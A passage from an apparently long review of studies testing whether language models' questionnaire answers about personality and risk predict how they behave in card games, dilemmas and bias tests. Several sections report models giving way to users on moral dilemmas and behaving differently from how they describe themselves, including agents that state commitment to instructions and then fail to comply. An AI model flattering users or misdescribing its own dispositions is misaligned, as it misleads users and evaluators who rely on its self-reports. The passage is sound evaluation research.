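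Raw counts are still useful for some comparisons. If every model sees the same board in the same words, they all share the same benchmark, so a researcher can rank them without knowing its value. Comparing one model before and after a change also works, if the change affects its attitude to risk and not its arithmetic. But the ranking still reflects skill and obedience as well as boldness. Correlations between card counts and questionnaire answers, such as the modest ones Kocielnik and colleagues found in 11 models, therefore don't isolate boldness.

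### Scoring that separates skill from taste

According to UBC Sauder, the card task was designed to separately assess risk preference, use of information and closeness to the best solution. Models' results can be scored the same way.

The simplest improvement is to subtract the benchmark from the count. Sixteen cards then becomes about +9.5 on the board where 6 or 7 is best, and −7 on the board where 23 is best. But the result still depends heavily on the choice of boards. Where the best choice is zero, a player can't turn too few cards, so every error looks like boldness. A player who picks numbers from 0 to 32 at random would seem about 12 cards too bold on average over the 27 boards. The same random player would look risk-neutral in the balloon task, where the benchmark is in the middle of the range. Boards with a best number of about 14 to 19 leave room for error on both sides.

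Measuring how many cards a player is from the ideal number can also exaggerate small differences. With two loss cards, gains of 30 and a loss of 250, a player who turns 16 cards instead of the ideal 14 scores only about one point less on average, so it would be hard to call that player bold. Measuring the points lost avoids this problem, as long as the researcher also records whether the player turned too many cards or too few.

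The other approach is to change the payoffs and see whether the choices change accordingly. Raising the gain from 10 to 30 points, with one loss card worth −250, moves the risk-neutral choice from 6 or 7 cards to 23. A cautious player who understands the game might go from 3 to 15. A player who guesses half the deck will choose 16 both times, and a random player will also average 16. The boards used with people also allow a test in which the answer should not change. With one loss card, gains of 10 with a loss of 250, 20 with 500, and 30 with 750 all have the same best number of cards, since multiplying both amounts by the same factor multiplies every score by that factor. A model that turns more cards as the gains rise is probably neglecting the loss, while one that turns fewer may be reacting to the higher stakes, as a risk-averse person might.

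*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to poker. It raised the cost of entering each hand and measured how steeply each model's willingness to play and to raise fell. Most models played fewer hands, but some cut back on everything, while others kept playing and only raised less often. A fixed count of hands played would not have shown this difference. Interpreting a slope still requires a benchmark, as interpreting a count does, because higher forced bets also make the pot more valuable. Playing fewer hands therefore isn't automatically the right response, and a model that does so may have misjudged the game.

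Even a good set of boards can't always distinguish a cautious player from one who calculates poorly and happens to guess low. To test whether a model has understood the rules, researchers can ask what it would score if the seventh card were bad. To take arithmetic out of the task, they can list the average score and the chance of a loss for each number of cards, and ask the model to choose. Leaving out the instruction to maximise points would then give it some freedom to prefer a safer option. If a model still turned 16 cards after being shown that 6 would score more on average with a lower chance of a loss, bad arithmetic would no longer be a good explanation.

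## Comparing questionnaire scores with behaviour across models

Han and colleagues tested 28 predictions about personality and behaviour, including that models with higher self-regulation scores would turn fewer cards. Kocielnik and colleagues later wrote that tests of this kind have failed most consistently for risk-taking.

### Six traits and five kinds of behaviour

The Big Five Inventory and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire gave each model six trait scores, and the behavioural tasks gave it five more scores. One was the number of cards it turned. The researchers measured stereotyping with an adapted Implicit Association Test, in which the model sorted words such as "joy" and "violence" into two social groups, for example Black and White. They also asked questions that the model had to answer with a confidence rating from 0 to 10, which gave one score for overconfidence and another for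 whether the model repeated its rating when asked again. The last task measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. The model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a comment from a user who preferred the opposite answer.

The expected directions came from earlier research on people. Extraverted people take more risks, for example, while conscientious, agreeable and self-regulated people take fewer. The human evidence was unclear for two of the 30 trait–behaviour pairs, which left 28 predictions.

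Instruction tuning made the models' questionnaire answers steadier and the correlations between their trait scores more like people's. Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness rose and fell together, and neuroticism moved the other way. If questionnaire scores predict behaviour in any models, they should do so in instruction-tuned ones.

The comparison with behaviour used the 12 instruction-tuned models, with 27 runs each. The researchers analysed the results with mixed-effects regression, a method for data that contain repeated measurements from the same source, and estimated how much each behaviour changed as a trait score rose. (The summary of the version presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives the total number of models as 18 and reaches the same conclusions.)

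### Links that run in both directions

About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant by the usual standard, meaning that an association at least as strong would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real link. Of these significant associations, 52% ran in the direction expected from people.

The coefficients below show how this happened. Each is the change in behaviour for a one-point rise in the trait score, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5% level. Their size depends on the units of each scale, so they can't be compared with correlations or between rows.

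| Trait and behaviour | Expected from people | All models | Small models | Large models | LLaMA family | Qwen family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation and cards turned | Negative | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.16* |
| Conscientiousness and cards turned | Negative | 0.76 | −0.31 | 3.54 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| Extraversion and cards turned | Positive | −0.66 | −1.89 | 1.05 | −1.48 | 0.23 |
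| Agreeableness and sycophancy | Positive | 0.91 | −10.46* | 6.61* | −2.90 | −1.80 |

Across all the models, self-regulation scores had essentially no relationship with the number of cards flipped. But in the four Qwen models, made by Alibaba, higher scores went with fewer cards flipped (p < 0.001), as they do in people.

The negative link between self-regulation scores and the number of cards turned may not mean that the Qwen models have something like self-control. Conscientiousness overlaps heavily with self-regulation, yet in the same four models higher conscientiousness scores went with turning more cards, though this result was not quite significant. The four models also differ greatly in size. If the larger ones both score higher on self-regulation and do the arithmetic better, the link will be negative on any board where the best number of cards is low.

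Higher agreeableness went with much less sycophancy in small models and with more sycophancy in large ones. Both links were significant, but they nearly cancelled out in the pooled data. Someone who knew only that the two traits were related in language models could not predict the direction of the relationship in a new model.

Of the associations tested, 24% were significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. If 5% were flukes, split evenly between the two directions, and the other 19% were the same links found in people, about 90% of the significant associations (21.5 out of every 24) would have run in the expected direction. The actual figure was 52%. A model's ratings may well be connected with its behaviour, but the significant associations went against the human pattern about as often as they matched it.

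The test settings could explain the connection between the two scores. If a change of system prompt made a model both rate itself lower and name a larger number of cards, the scores would be linked even if no disposition affected both. The 24% may also be too high, because 27 runs of one model provide less information than 27 people would.

Han and colleagues also counted how often each model's associations ran in the expected direction, whether or not they were significant. Most models were near 50%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64% (18 of 28 predictions), GPT-4o 68% (19 of 28) and Qwen3-235B 82% (23 of 28). Random guessing would get at least 18 of the 28 directions right about 9% of the time, at least 19 about 4% of the time, and at least 23 about once in 2,200 attempts.

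The coin comparison overstates the evidence because the predictions aren't independent. A model's traits rise and fall together, so one chance result can produce several matches. To account for this, the researchers also resampled whole traits and whole tasks, and reported the more conservative margin of error. Only Qwen3-235B's margin still excluded 50%. It is the best candidate for a model whose self-description is informative about its behaviour, and later studies that included versions of it offer a partial check.

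### Scenarios matched to the questionnaire

A weak link between questionnaire scores for one trait and behaviour in a card game is hard to interpret. The task could be the cause, because a single game may involve several traits as well as arithmetic. Some researchers have therefore built behavioural tests around the questionnaire items themselves.

Ai, He and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this comparison in *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not*. They turned 180 personality statements into 180 everyday scenarios. Sixteen people, one for each Myers-Briggs personality type, supplied situations from their own lives, each with one action that fitted the statement and one that contradicted it. Respondents used one seven-point scale to rate how well each statement described them and another to rate which action applied to them. Of the 12 models the researchers tried, only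 seven gave valid answers, and only five gave answers reliable enough to use.

Rank correlation measures agreement by comparing the order of two sets of scores, ignoring the distances between them. It averaged 0.22 for the five models and 0.78 for 16 people. The models' two ratings were within one point of each other on 57% of the pairs, compared with 85% for people. GPT-4 scored 79%, which is inside the human range, while the other four models scored between 47% and 53%. Two numbers picked at random from a seven-point scale would be within one point of each other 39% of the time.

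The human correlation of 0.78 is far above the 0.1 or less that psychologists find between risk questionnaires and risk tasks. This is expected, because saying which action "applies to you" is still a self-report. Ai and colleagues were therefore comparing general self-descriptions with specific ones, and for four of the five models, even those didn't agree very well.

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, went further and checked their scenarios on people. They argue that tasks like those of Han and colleagues mix several traits, so they designed each scenario to measure one narrow part of a Big Five trait, such as organisation or anxiety. In each, the respondent gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate or how much extra to pay, and explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 then scores the number and explanation together from 1 to 5. On a sample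 of 200 responses, its score was within one point of the human raters' score for 98.5% of them.

Yang and colleagues kept a scenario only if people's scores on it correlated significantly with their answers to a Big Five questionnaire, and they rewrote and retested those that failed over three rounds. They ended up with eleven scenarios, each tested on 47 or 94 people, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.54. They acknowledge that this procedure could inflate the correlations, because scenarios that pass by chance are kept. The score also depends partly on a written explanation, in which the respondent can again describe itself.

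To measure the mismatch, they took the difference between the questionnaire score and the behaviour score on each of the five traits, squared it and averaged the results:

gap = ⅕ × Σ (questionnaire score − behaviour score)².

They calculated this for each of three runs per model and averaged the results. People had a gap of 0.445, which corresponds to a typical difference of about two thirds of a point on the five-point scale. Eleven of the 14 models had a larger gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was close to the human figure at 0.505, while MiniMax-M2.5 had the largest gap at 2.170, a typical difference of about one and a half points.

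A small gap isn't always a good sign, because a model that gives middling answers to everything will also have one. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, had the smallest gap, 0.189, and its questionnaire and behaviour scores both stayed near the middle of the scale. Among the larger Qwen3 models, the gap grew with size, from 0.234 to 0.849 to 1.541. The researchers warn that these models also differ in training, so size may not be the cause.

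The gap of 1.541 belongs to a version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering. It is one of the worst results in Yang and colleagues' study, while a closely related model has the best record in Han and colleagues' study. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Han and colleagues looked at whether behaviour changes in the right direction when a trait score does, and Yang and colleagues looked at whether the two scores are at the same level. A model could rate its conscientiousness 1.6 points too high every time, as this one did, and still turn fewer cards in the runs where its rating was highest. Its ratings would then be good enough for comparing its runs with each other, but they would overstate how conscientiously it behaves.

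The published averages can also be used to check whether models with higher trait scores behave accordingly. Across the 14 models, questionnaire and behaviour scores correlate at about 0.45 for conscientiousness, −0.42 for neuroticism, and between −0.2 and 0.1 for the other three traits. With this few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant, so none of these can be distinguished from zero. Still, some are positive and some negative, and their average is close to zero, as in the earlier study, even though people had validated these scenarios. This suggests that badly chosen tasks don't explain the whole mismatch.

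### No constant exaggeration to correct for

Yang and colleagues' results only partly support the idea that models' questionnaire scores are too favourable by a fixed amount, which users could subtract. All 14 models scored higher on conscientiousness than their choices suggested, by 0.18 to 1.60 points, and 13 scored lower on neuroticism. On openness, however, nine of the 14 scored lower than their choices suggested.

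The findings on impulsivity are harder to reconcile. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), all 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most acted impulsively in scenarios derived from the questionnaire statements. The models' self-ratings also often failed to predict their behavioural rankings. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports the reverse for one kind of impulsivity, acting rashly when upset. Models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in concrete situations, and this was the widest gap in the study.

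Part of the disagreement may come from how the trait is defined, since some people are rash only when upset. The model's role also matters. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, the same model's behavioural profile changed depending on whether it was making its own decision, giving advice or carrying out a task. Profiles from different roles had an average correlation of 0.76, but the lowest was 0.37, so one questionnaire score can't match all of them equally well.

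### Questionnaires and ordinary replies

People rarely use chatbots for card-flipping tasks. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared questionnaires with the replies models would give to everyday requests and personal dilemmas. They used 104 real queries with five possible replies each. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking. These ratings made it possible to link particular replies to the Big Five traits and to ten basic values, such as benevolence and power.

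The researchers calculated the probability that each of eight open models would write each reply, instead of asking the models to choose one. For each model, they averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over all the replies linked to a trait. This produced a ranking of the traits that they could compare with the ranking from a questionnaire.

Scores on two personality questionnaires of different lengths agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. They agreed less with replies, at 0.26 for the longer questionnaire and 0.11 for the shorter one. The results for values were similar, at 0.74 between questionnaires and about 0.3 between questionnaires and replies. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they would identify with, so the mismatch isn't simply a fault in the set of replies.

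Qwen3-235B's replies matched the longer personality questionnaire better than any other model's, with a correlation of 0.90, but their correlation with the shorter version was 0.05. Each correlation is based on the ranking of only five traits, so swapping a couple of places can change it drastically. These results, together with the wide gap in the model's reasoning version, make the 82% look less like evidence of a coherent personality.

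Song and colleagues also suggest why the questionnaires agree with each other but not with the replies. An item such as "has a forgiving nature" is easy to recognise as a measure of agreeableness. When the researchers asked seven of the models which trait each item measured, the models did well on the questionnaires and very poorly on the everyday replies. A model that recognises the trait can answer all the items about it consistently without having the trait.

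To test whether obvious wording made the models' answers look consistent, the researchers rewrote the items. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait an item belonged to accounted for 49% of the variation in a model's answers to the original personality questionnaire, but 24% after the rewrite. The questionnaires also agreed somewhat better with the replies. This is good evidence that obvious wording produces much of the apparent consistency.

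Recognition may also explain part of the effect of instruction tuning. In the values questionnaire, tuning made answers about the same value more alike when the wording was obvious, but not when the researchers had disguised it. They found no consistent effect of this kind in the personality questionnaire, however, so it is uncertain whether recognition explains the steadier personality scores that Han and colleagues found after tuning.

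In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, before each decision, models with an assigned personality had to name their traits, work out which ones the situation involved, and plan how to act consistently with them. The gap between questionnaire scores and behaviour shrank in 12 of 13 models, by 21% on average. Part of the gap may therefore arise because nothing in a scenario prompts the model to consider the trait. But most of the gap remained, and the experiment ran each model only once in each condition.

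Questionnaire scores may also differ from behaviour because the items were written for people, but *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a mismatch even with a questionnaire designed for language models. The behaviour in that study included responses to ordinary requests, such as starting a fairy tale or explaining the internet to a ten-year-old.

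### A preference for one end of the scale

All of these comparisons assume that the differences between models' scores are related to traits. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested this on 56 models and found that most of the differences came from a preference for high or low numbers, whatever the item was about.

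They could separate the two with the help of reverse-scored items. An anxious respondent should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". One that merely likes high numbers will agree with both. Let *F* be the average answer to the items worded towards the trait, *R* the average answer to the items worded against it, and *m* the middle of the scale. Then

trait = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

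bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4 on both kinds of item has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1.

Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with one kind of item agreed less with the other, whereas models that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with the other. Five models gave the same number to every item. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. The most capable models were less biased than other models but more biased than people. Bias also affected behavioural tasks. For example, a model favoured the lottery labelled B regardless of what it paid.

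A preference for high numbers could produce the kind of results that Han and colleagues found. In the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, 37 items count towards the total and 26 count against it, so a model that raises every answer by one point scores 11 points higher. If it also prefers high numbers in the card task, it will turn more cards. It would then look both more self-controlled and more reckless, the opposite of the human pattern. In a questionnaire with mostly reversed items, the same preference would lower the self-control score, and the two measures would be related in the expected direction.

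It is unclear how often models tend towards high numbers in both questionnaires and tasks. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more stable within one type of measure than between the two, so a model that gives high ratings won't necessarily name a high number of cards. This tendency also can't explain the negative link between self-regulation and cards in the Qwen family, because it would make that link more positive.

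## Asking about the task itself, in the same or a separate conversation

Broad trait scores may predict card-turning poorly because Big Five items such as "worries a lot" have nothing to do with cards. In their comparison of questionnaires, Kocielnik and colleagues also asked each model about the specific game it would play. They varied whether the model could see its answers while playing.

### Questions about one strategy in one game

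The narrower questions follow the Theory of Planned Behavior. According to this theory, people form an intention to act when they think the action is a good idea (attitude), feel that others expect it of them (subjective norm) and believe they can carry it out (perceived behavioural control). The intention then leads to the action.

For the card task, the researchers explained the rules and named a strategy, either "loss-averse" or "gain-seeking". On a scale from 1 to 7, the model rated 13 statements about following that strategy over the next 20 rounds. In one attitude statement, the strategy is "a sensible choice for me", and one intention statement begins "I intend to follow a gain-seeking strategy consistently".

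The other three tasks were versions of Han and colleagues' tests of sycophancy (52 moral dilemmas), honesty (confidence ratings on 30 questions) and implicit bias (sorting words into social groups). Each task had its own pair of strategies, such as using independent judgement or deferring to the user when uncertain.

The researchers tested eleven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, each in 27 settings, as in the earlier study. They gave each model the questionnaire and the task both in one conversation and in separate conversations with identical settings. They scored how closely the behaviour matched the strategy named in the questionnaire, correlated that score with the ratings within each model, and averaged the correlations across models.

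| Task | Rating used | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card task | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Big Five scores were much worse at predicting behaviour, even when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. The researchers picked two relevant traits for each task, which gave 88 combinations of model, task and trait. Only 3 of the 88 correlations were significant, about as many as chance would produce.

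This comparison was uneven, as Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge, because only the narrower questions name the behaviour. The Big Five scores were also unreliable. When a model answered the Big Five again in another conversation with the same settings, its openness scores correlated at 0.01 with the earlier ones, and no trait exceeded 0.10. The differences between settings were mostly noise, so they couldn't predict card-turning. Differences between models may be more informative. Models with higher average neuroticism turned fewer cards, as the researchers expected from people. But that result rests on 11 models and was one of eight such comparisons. The only other significant one, between openness and stereotyping, went against expectations.

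### Is the agreement as strong as in people?

Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the narrower questions reach "human-level coherence" within a shared conversation. The pooled correlation is 0.40, not far below the 0.47 correlation found between people's intentions and actions.

The average excludes implicit bias because the theory concerns deliberate actions. It also depends heavily on honesty, where the two ratings correlated with behaviour at 0.56 and 0.67. Without honesty, the pooled figure falls to about 0.26. For the card task, the study's only measure of risk-taking, the figure is about 0.18 with both ratings included. Intention, the better of the two ratings, correlated with behaviour at 0.22, which is close to the correlation between broad traits and behaviour in people. Only four of the 11 models had a significant positive correlation on the intention rating. Claude Haiku 4.5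 reached 0.78, while LLaMA 3.3 70B, LLaMA 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o mini were all within 0.10 of zero.

The correlation for the card task rose to 0.46 when the researchers took the difference between a model's ratings of the two strategies in each setting and compared it with the difference in cards turned. This removes any general preference for high ratings, which Meyer and colleagues found to be common. The card task was also the only one in which ratings and choices rose together among answers about the same strategy. In the honesty and sycophancy data, the points form two clusters, one per strategy, so those correlations mostly show that models rated one strategy higher and also followed it more closely.

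The correlation of 0.46 is the best evidence in the study that models' answers about the card game are connected with how they play it. But the questions and the game were in the same conversation, and the correlation pools models that may differ in how strongly wording affects them. If changing the named strategy shifted both ratings and play a lot in some models and neither in others, pooling them would produce a positive correlation even if none of the models had a stable attitude to risk.

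People also have to hold their intentions for longer. Someone who states an intention on Monday and acts on Friday usually can't reread the questionnaire when they choose, whereas a model in a shared conversation still has every rating in its context.

### A common cause, or an earlier answer at work

When a model's questionnaire answers correlate with its choices in the same conversation, there are two possible explanations. Something the model learned in training may shape both, or the questionnaire may influence the choices because it is still in the conversation, an effect psychologists call priming. Moving the questionnaire to a separate conversation removes the priming but not any shared influence from training.

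For sycophancy, the correlation disappeared. That alone doesn't establish priming, because the models might have described themselves differently the second time. Kocielnik and colleagues then compared the ratings and the behaviour separately across the two arrangements. In the table below, a correlation near 1 means the same settings produced similar results in both arrangements.

| Task | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behaviour |
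|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card task | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | 0.52 | 0.98 |

In the sycophancy task, the models' self-descriptions stayed much the same but their behaviour changed completely, which is strong evidence of priming. The honesty results look more like the effect of a common cause, because self-descriptions and behaviour were both fairly consistent and most of the correlation between them remained. However, three models account for most of that correlation. Their correlations in separate conversations were between 0.86 and 0.97, while those of seven others were 0.15 or below.

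The card task fits neither pattern. Models' answers about their strategy were less consistent (0.23) than their behaviour (0.41), although Kocielnik and colleagues describe self-reports as highly consistent across all four tasks. Two scores that repeat this poorly can't correlate strongly even if they share a cause. The drop from 0.22 to 0.12 was also too small to be significant, so it is unclear whether the models lack a stable attitude to this game or the questions fail to measure it.

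Across all four tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a positive link in separate conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0.75 in the same conversation to 0.65 in separate ones, and LLaMA 3.3 70B rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen3-235B, whose behaviour had matched the human pattern best in Han and colleagues' study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. A link that persists in separate conversations still doesn't prove a common cause. In their later work on risk-taking inside models, Kocielnik and colleagues call agreement between outputs alone "weak evidence of a shared disposition".

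Task-specific questions are also useful only if the answers vary. The models' average ratings of their attitude to risk-taking in the card game were nearly identical, at about 5.7 to 5.8 out of 7, so they give a buyer little basis for comparing models. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Before each task, agents built on three different models stated their commitment to complying with their instructions, and every statement scored at least 4 out of 5. The agents then failed to comply in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the statements were so similar, they couldn't be used to predict which runs would fail.

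### How far a questionnaire moves behaviour

The average behaviour in each arrangement gives a more direct picture of priming than the correlations do.

| What came before the task | Cards turned | Dilemmas on which the model gave way to the user |
|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire in the conversation | 8.9 | 55% |
| Questions about a cautious or independent strategy | 8.1 | 0% |
| Questions about a gain-seeking or deferential strategy | 18.9 | 43% |
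| Big Five questionnaire | 13.2 | 17% |

Thirteen questions about a gain-seeking strategy more than doubled the number of cards. The payoffs help to put these numbers in context. In this version of the game, a loss card cancels everything won in the round and deducts a penalty as well. With *m* good cards and *L* loss cards still face down, a gain of *g* per card, a penalty of *l* and winnings of *w* so far, another card pays on average as long as

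*m* × *g* > *L* × (*l* + *w*).

In one example from the study, with two loss cards, gains of 15 and a penalty of 75, the risk-neutral choice is to turn 7 cards. Across all 27 payoff combinations, the risk-neutral choice averages about 8 cards and never exceeds 15. Without a questionnaire, the models turned about as many cards on average as a risk-neutral player would, though they may have turned too many on some boards and too few on others. Questions about loss aversion barely changed the models' average, but questions about gain-seeking pushed it above the risk-neutral choice for even the most generous board.

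The Big Five questionnaire also had a substantial effect, although it mentions neither cards nor dilemmas. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that any self-description brings traits and values into the conversation, and that the model's later choices reflect them. That is plausible, but a long questionnaire on any subject might change later choices, and the study had no neutral comparison, such as 44 questions about geography, to test this.

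In the sycophancy test, models gave way on more than half the dilemmas when no questionnaire came first, and less often after every kind of questionnaire. A safety test that put the questionnaire and the dilemmas in one conversation would underestimate how sycophantic the models are with users. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend separate conversations for tests meant to predict behaviour in deployment.

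Their experiment can't separate the effect of a model's answers from the effect of the questions. A model that reads the words "gain-seeking strategy" 13 times may take them as a hint about how to play, whatever ratings it gives. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) isolated the effect of the answer. Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as a model's reply to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked another question about the same subject. Everything else stayed the same, so only that word could have caused a difference.

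The inserted answer affected the next one in all 22 open models. In 21 of them, it changed the probability of "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. An earlier "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in 12% to 100% of the question pairs, depending on the model. Some of the shifts toward "No" make sense, since calling chess a sport is a reason not to call it mainly a hobby. But in one Qwen model, changing only the system prompt raised the share of pairs that shifted toward "Yes" from 12% to 81%.

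Armstrong studied short yes-or-no judgements, which may work differently from a rating followed by a gamble. If the two work similarly, priming could also make a model act against its own description. That might explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers and behaviour correlated at −0.53 in shared conversations but 0.10 in separate ones.

Questions about intentions can also change what people do. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 tests and found a small average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. *The effect of mere-measurement of cognitions on physical activity behavior*, a trial with overweight and obese people, found that answering a planned-behaviour questionnaire had a similar effect (0.20) on how much exercise they later reported. Researchers disagree about how useful such effects are.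 Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary with the same title as Wood and colleagues' review, note that another review reached a different conclusion, and they see only a limited case for using the effect in public health. Given these small effects, a jump from about 9 cards to 19 would be remarkable in people.

### Does the reversed result for bias support the theory?

Kocielnik and colleagues included the word-sorting test partly as a control. Psychologists designed the original test to detect associations outside deliberate control, so stated intentions shouldn't predict the result. The researchers also raised the possibility of *compensatory effort*, in which people who try hard to suppress a bias show it more strongly.

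If both ideas are accepted, almost any result could count as support. A correlation near zero would have fitted the theory's limits, a negative one fits compensatory effort, and only a clearly positive one would have been hard to explain. The actual correlation was −0.59, the second strongest of the four in shared conversations, whereas a control should show a weak one.

People don't usually show a reversal either. A meta-analysis of 126 studies using the original test (Hofmann et al., 2005) found a positive average correlation, 0.24, between what people said and how they did on the test. The correlation was higher when the two measures corresponded more closely in content.

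A simpler explanation is that the scoring can produce the negative correlation by itself. Suppose a model rates its intention to sort words without bias at 7 and its intention to sort them quickly and intuitively at 3, then produces the same stereotyped sorting both times. That sorting matches the intuitive strategy well and the unbiased one badly, so the higher rating is paired with the worse match. The correlation is then strongly negative even though the model's behaviour never changed.

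The models' ratings differed greatly between the two strategies, but their sorting hardly did. When the researchers compared matched pairs using the raw bias scores, the correlation was weak and positive (0.16). The researchers also suggest that the models that endorse unbiased sorting most strongly produce the most stereotyped results, but the slope in their comparison across models was close to zero (−0.03).

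There is still a mismatch, because models state that they will sort without bias and then sort with it. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) had already used a similar test and found stereotyped sorting in eight models. But the evidence doesn't show that stronger intentions go with more bias. Kocielnik and colleagues also list implicit bias among the behaviours for which coherence survives separate conversations, which is odd because the surviving pattern is a contradiction.

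They attribute the stable sorting to associations fixed by training. The consistency of 0.98 supports this for the settings they tried, but the behaviour isn't completely fixed. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting models reason before they answer lowers some of their scores on this kind of test.

### Giving the model a character to play

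Separate conversations might weaken the link simply because temperature and seed don't give a model an identity that persists between conversations. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues replaced the 27 settings with 30 persona prompts, such as a former Olympic discus thrower, a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians and a youth pastor who plays video games. They used the same persona in both conversations.

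The personas made self-reports steadier, raising the consistency of stated intentions from 0.53 to 0.67 and that of openness from 0.01 to 0.61. But they didn't make behaviour match the self-reports much better. In separate conversations, the correlation for the card task was 0.12 without personas and 0.10 with them. For sycophancy it rose from −0.07 to 0.09, still close to zero, and for honesty it fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

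None of the nine models without a positive link gained one. The two models that had kept a positive link still had one, but it was weaker, at 0.50 for LLaMA 3.3 70B and 0.40 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A company that gives its chatbot a character could therefore get a more distinctive and repeatable self-description without a matching change in the chatbot's behaviour.

This was a mild test for risk-taking, though, because few of the character descriptions suggest how the character would treat a gamble. The researchers chose descriptions whose wording differed as much as possible. A professional racing driver might turn more cards than a youth pastor, but neither description requires it.

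## Changing the trait by prompt or training and watching the behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues had models play characters such as bus drivers and youth pastors. This made the models' self-reports more consistent across separate conversations, but hardly any of the characters were given a view on gambling. Other researchers have changed the relevant trait directly, by prompt or by training, and checked whether the models' choices change too.

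An experiment of this kind can give stronger evidence about cause than a correlation. Ratings and card counts might rise together because the model tends to give high numbers, or because a different system prompt happens to affect both. If a researcher changes only the persona, and the model then rates itself as more self-controlled and turns fewer cards, the persona must have caused both changes.

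If a model's self-ratings and its choices shift together, that doesn't show that a trait connects them. An actor cast as a miser will call himself stingy and also tip badly, because he is following the same script both times. The result can be more informative when the two don't shift together. If the ratings change a lot and the choices don't, whatever produced the ratings doesn't control the choices, at least in that task.

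### Disciplined and agreeable characters

Han and colleagues found a failure of this kind in their 12 instruction-tuned models. They replaced the neutral system prompts with characters described by three adjectives, such as "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented" for self-regulation or "agreeable, supportive, compassionate" for agreeableness. They tried three prompting strategies from earlier research. One began "You are a character who is", another asked the model to respond consistently with a first-person description, and the third told it to adopt an identity and adhere strictly to it. The models answered the questionnaires as every character, but did the card task only as the self-regulated ones and the sycophancy test only as the agreeable ones.

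The researchers then used logistic regression to test how well a run's scores predicted whether the model had a persona. If a score has a coefficient of β, each increase of one standard deviation in that score multiplies the odds that the model had a persona by e^β.

| Persona | Coefficient for the matching self-report | Coefficient for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (cards turned) |
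| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |

An increase of one standard deviation in the self-regulation score multiplied the odds of a persona by 9 to 18. The same increase in cards turned multiplied them by 0.87 to 1.22, and none of those results was significant. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because the self-report analysis included all six traits at once. The sycophancy results were also mostly null, though at least one prompting strategy produced a significant link.

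The self-regulation persona also raised conscientiousness scores on the questionnaires, even more than self-regulation scores, and lowered agreeableness and openness, although these traits normally rise together in instruction-tuned models. The models may have been playing the stock character of a strict and rather unfriendly disciplinarian.

Han and colleagues conclude that personas change models' self-reports but have little or inconsistent effect on their behaviour. One weakness of this conclusion for risk-taking is that the expected effect was small. Risk questionnaires and risk tasks correlate at only about 0.06 in people. If self-regulation and card-turning were related that weakly, raising self-regulation by two standard deviations would reduce the number of cards turned by about an eighth of a standard deviation, which this experiment could easily have missed.

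The other is that the task prompt tells the model to maximise points, and a disciplined, goal-oriented player with that aim has no obvious reason to turn fewer cards, especially on a generous board.

### Characters defined by risk, money or fairness

Personas have had much larger effects when they concern the choice itself. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, also one of Han and colleagues' 12 models, on a foraging game with nine locations, where location *L* earns *L*² points. A predator attacks more often at the higher-numbered locations, and each attack deducts 10 points. The model had to learn the odds from experience over 120 rounds. The personas described an attitude to risk without mentioning the game, and the researchers ran 800 copies of the model with one of three personas and 100 with none.

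| Persona | Average location, last 60 rounds | Points per round | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
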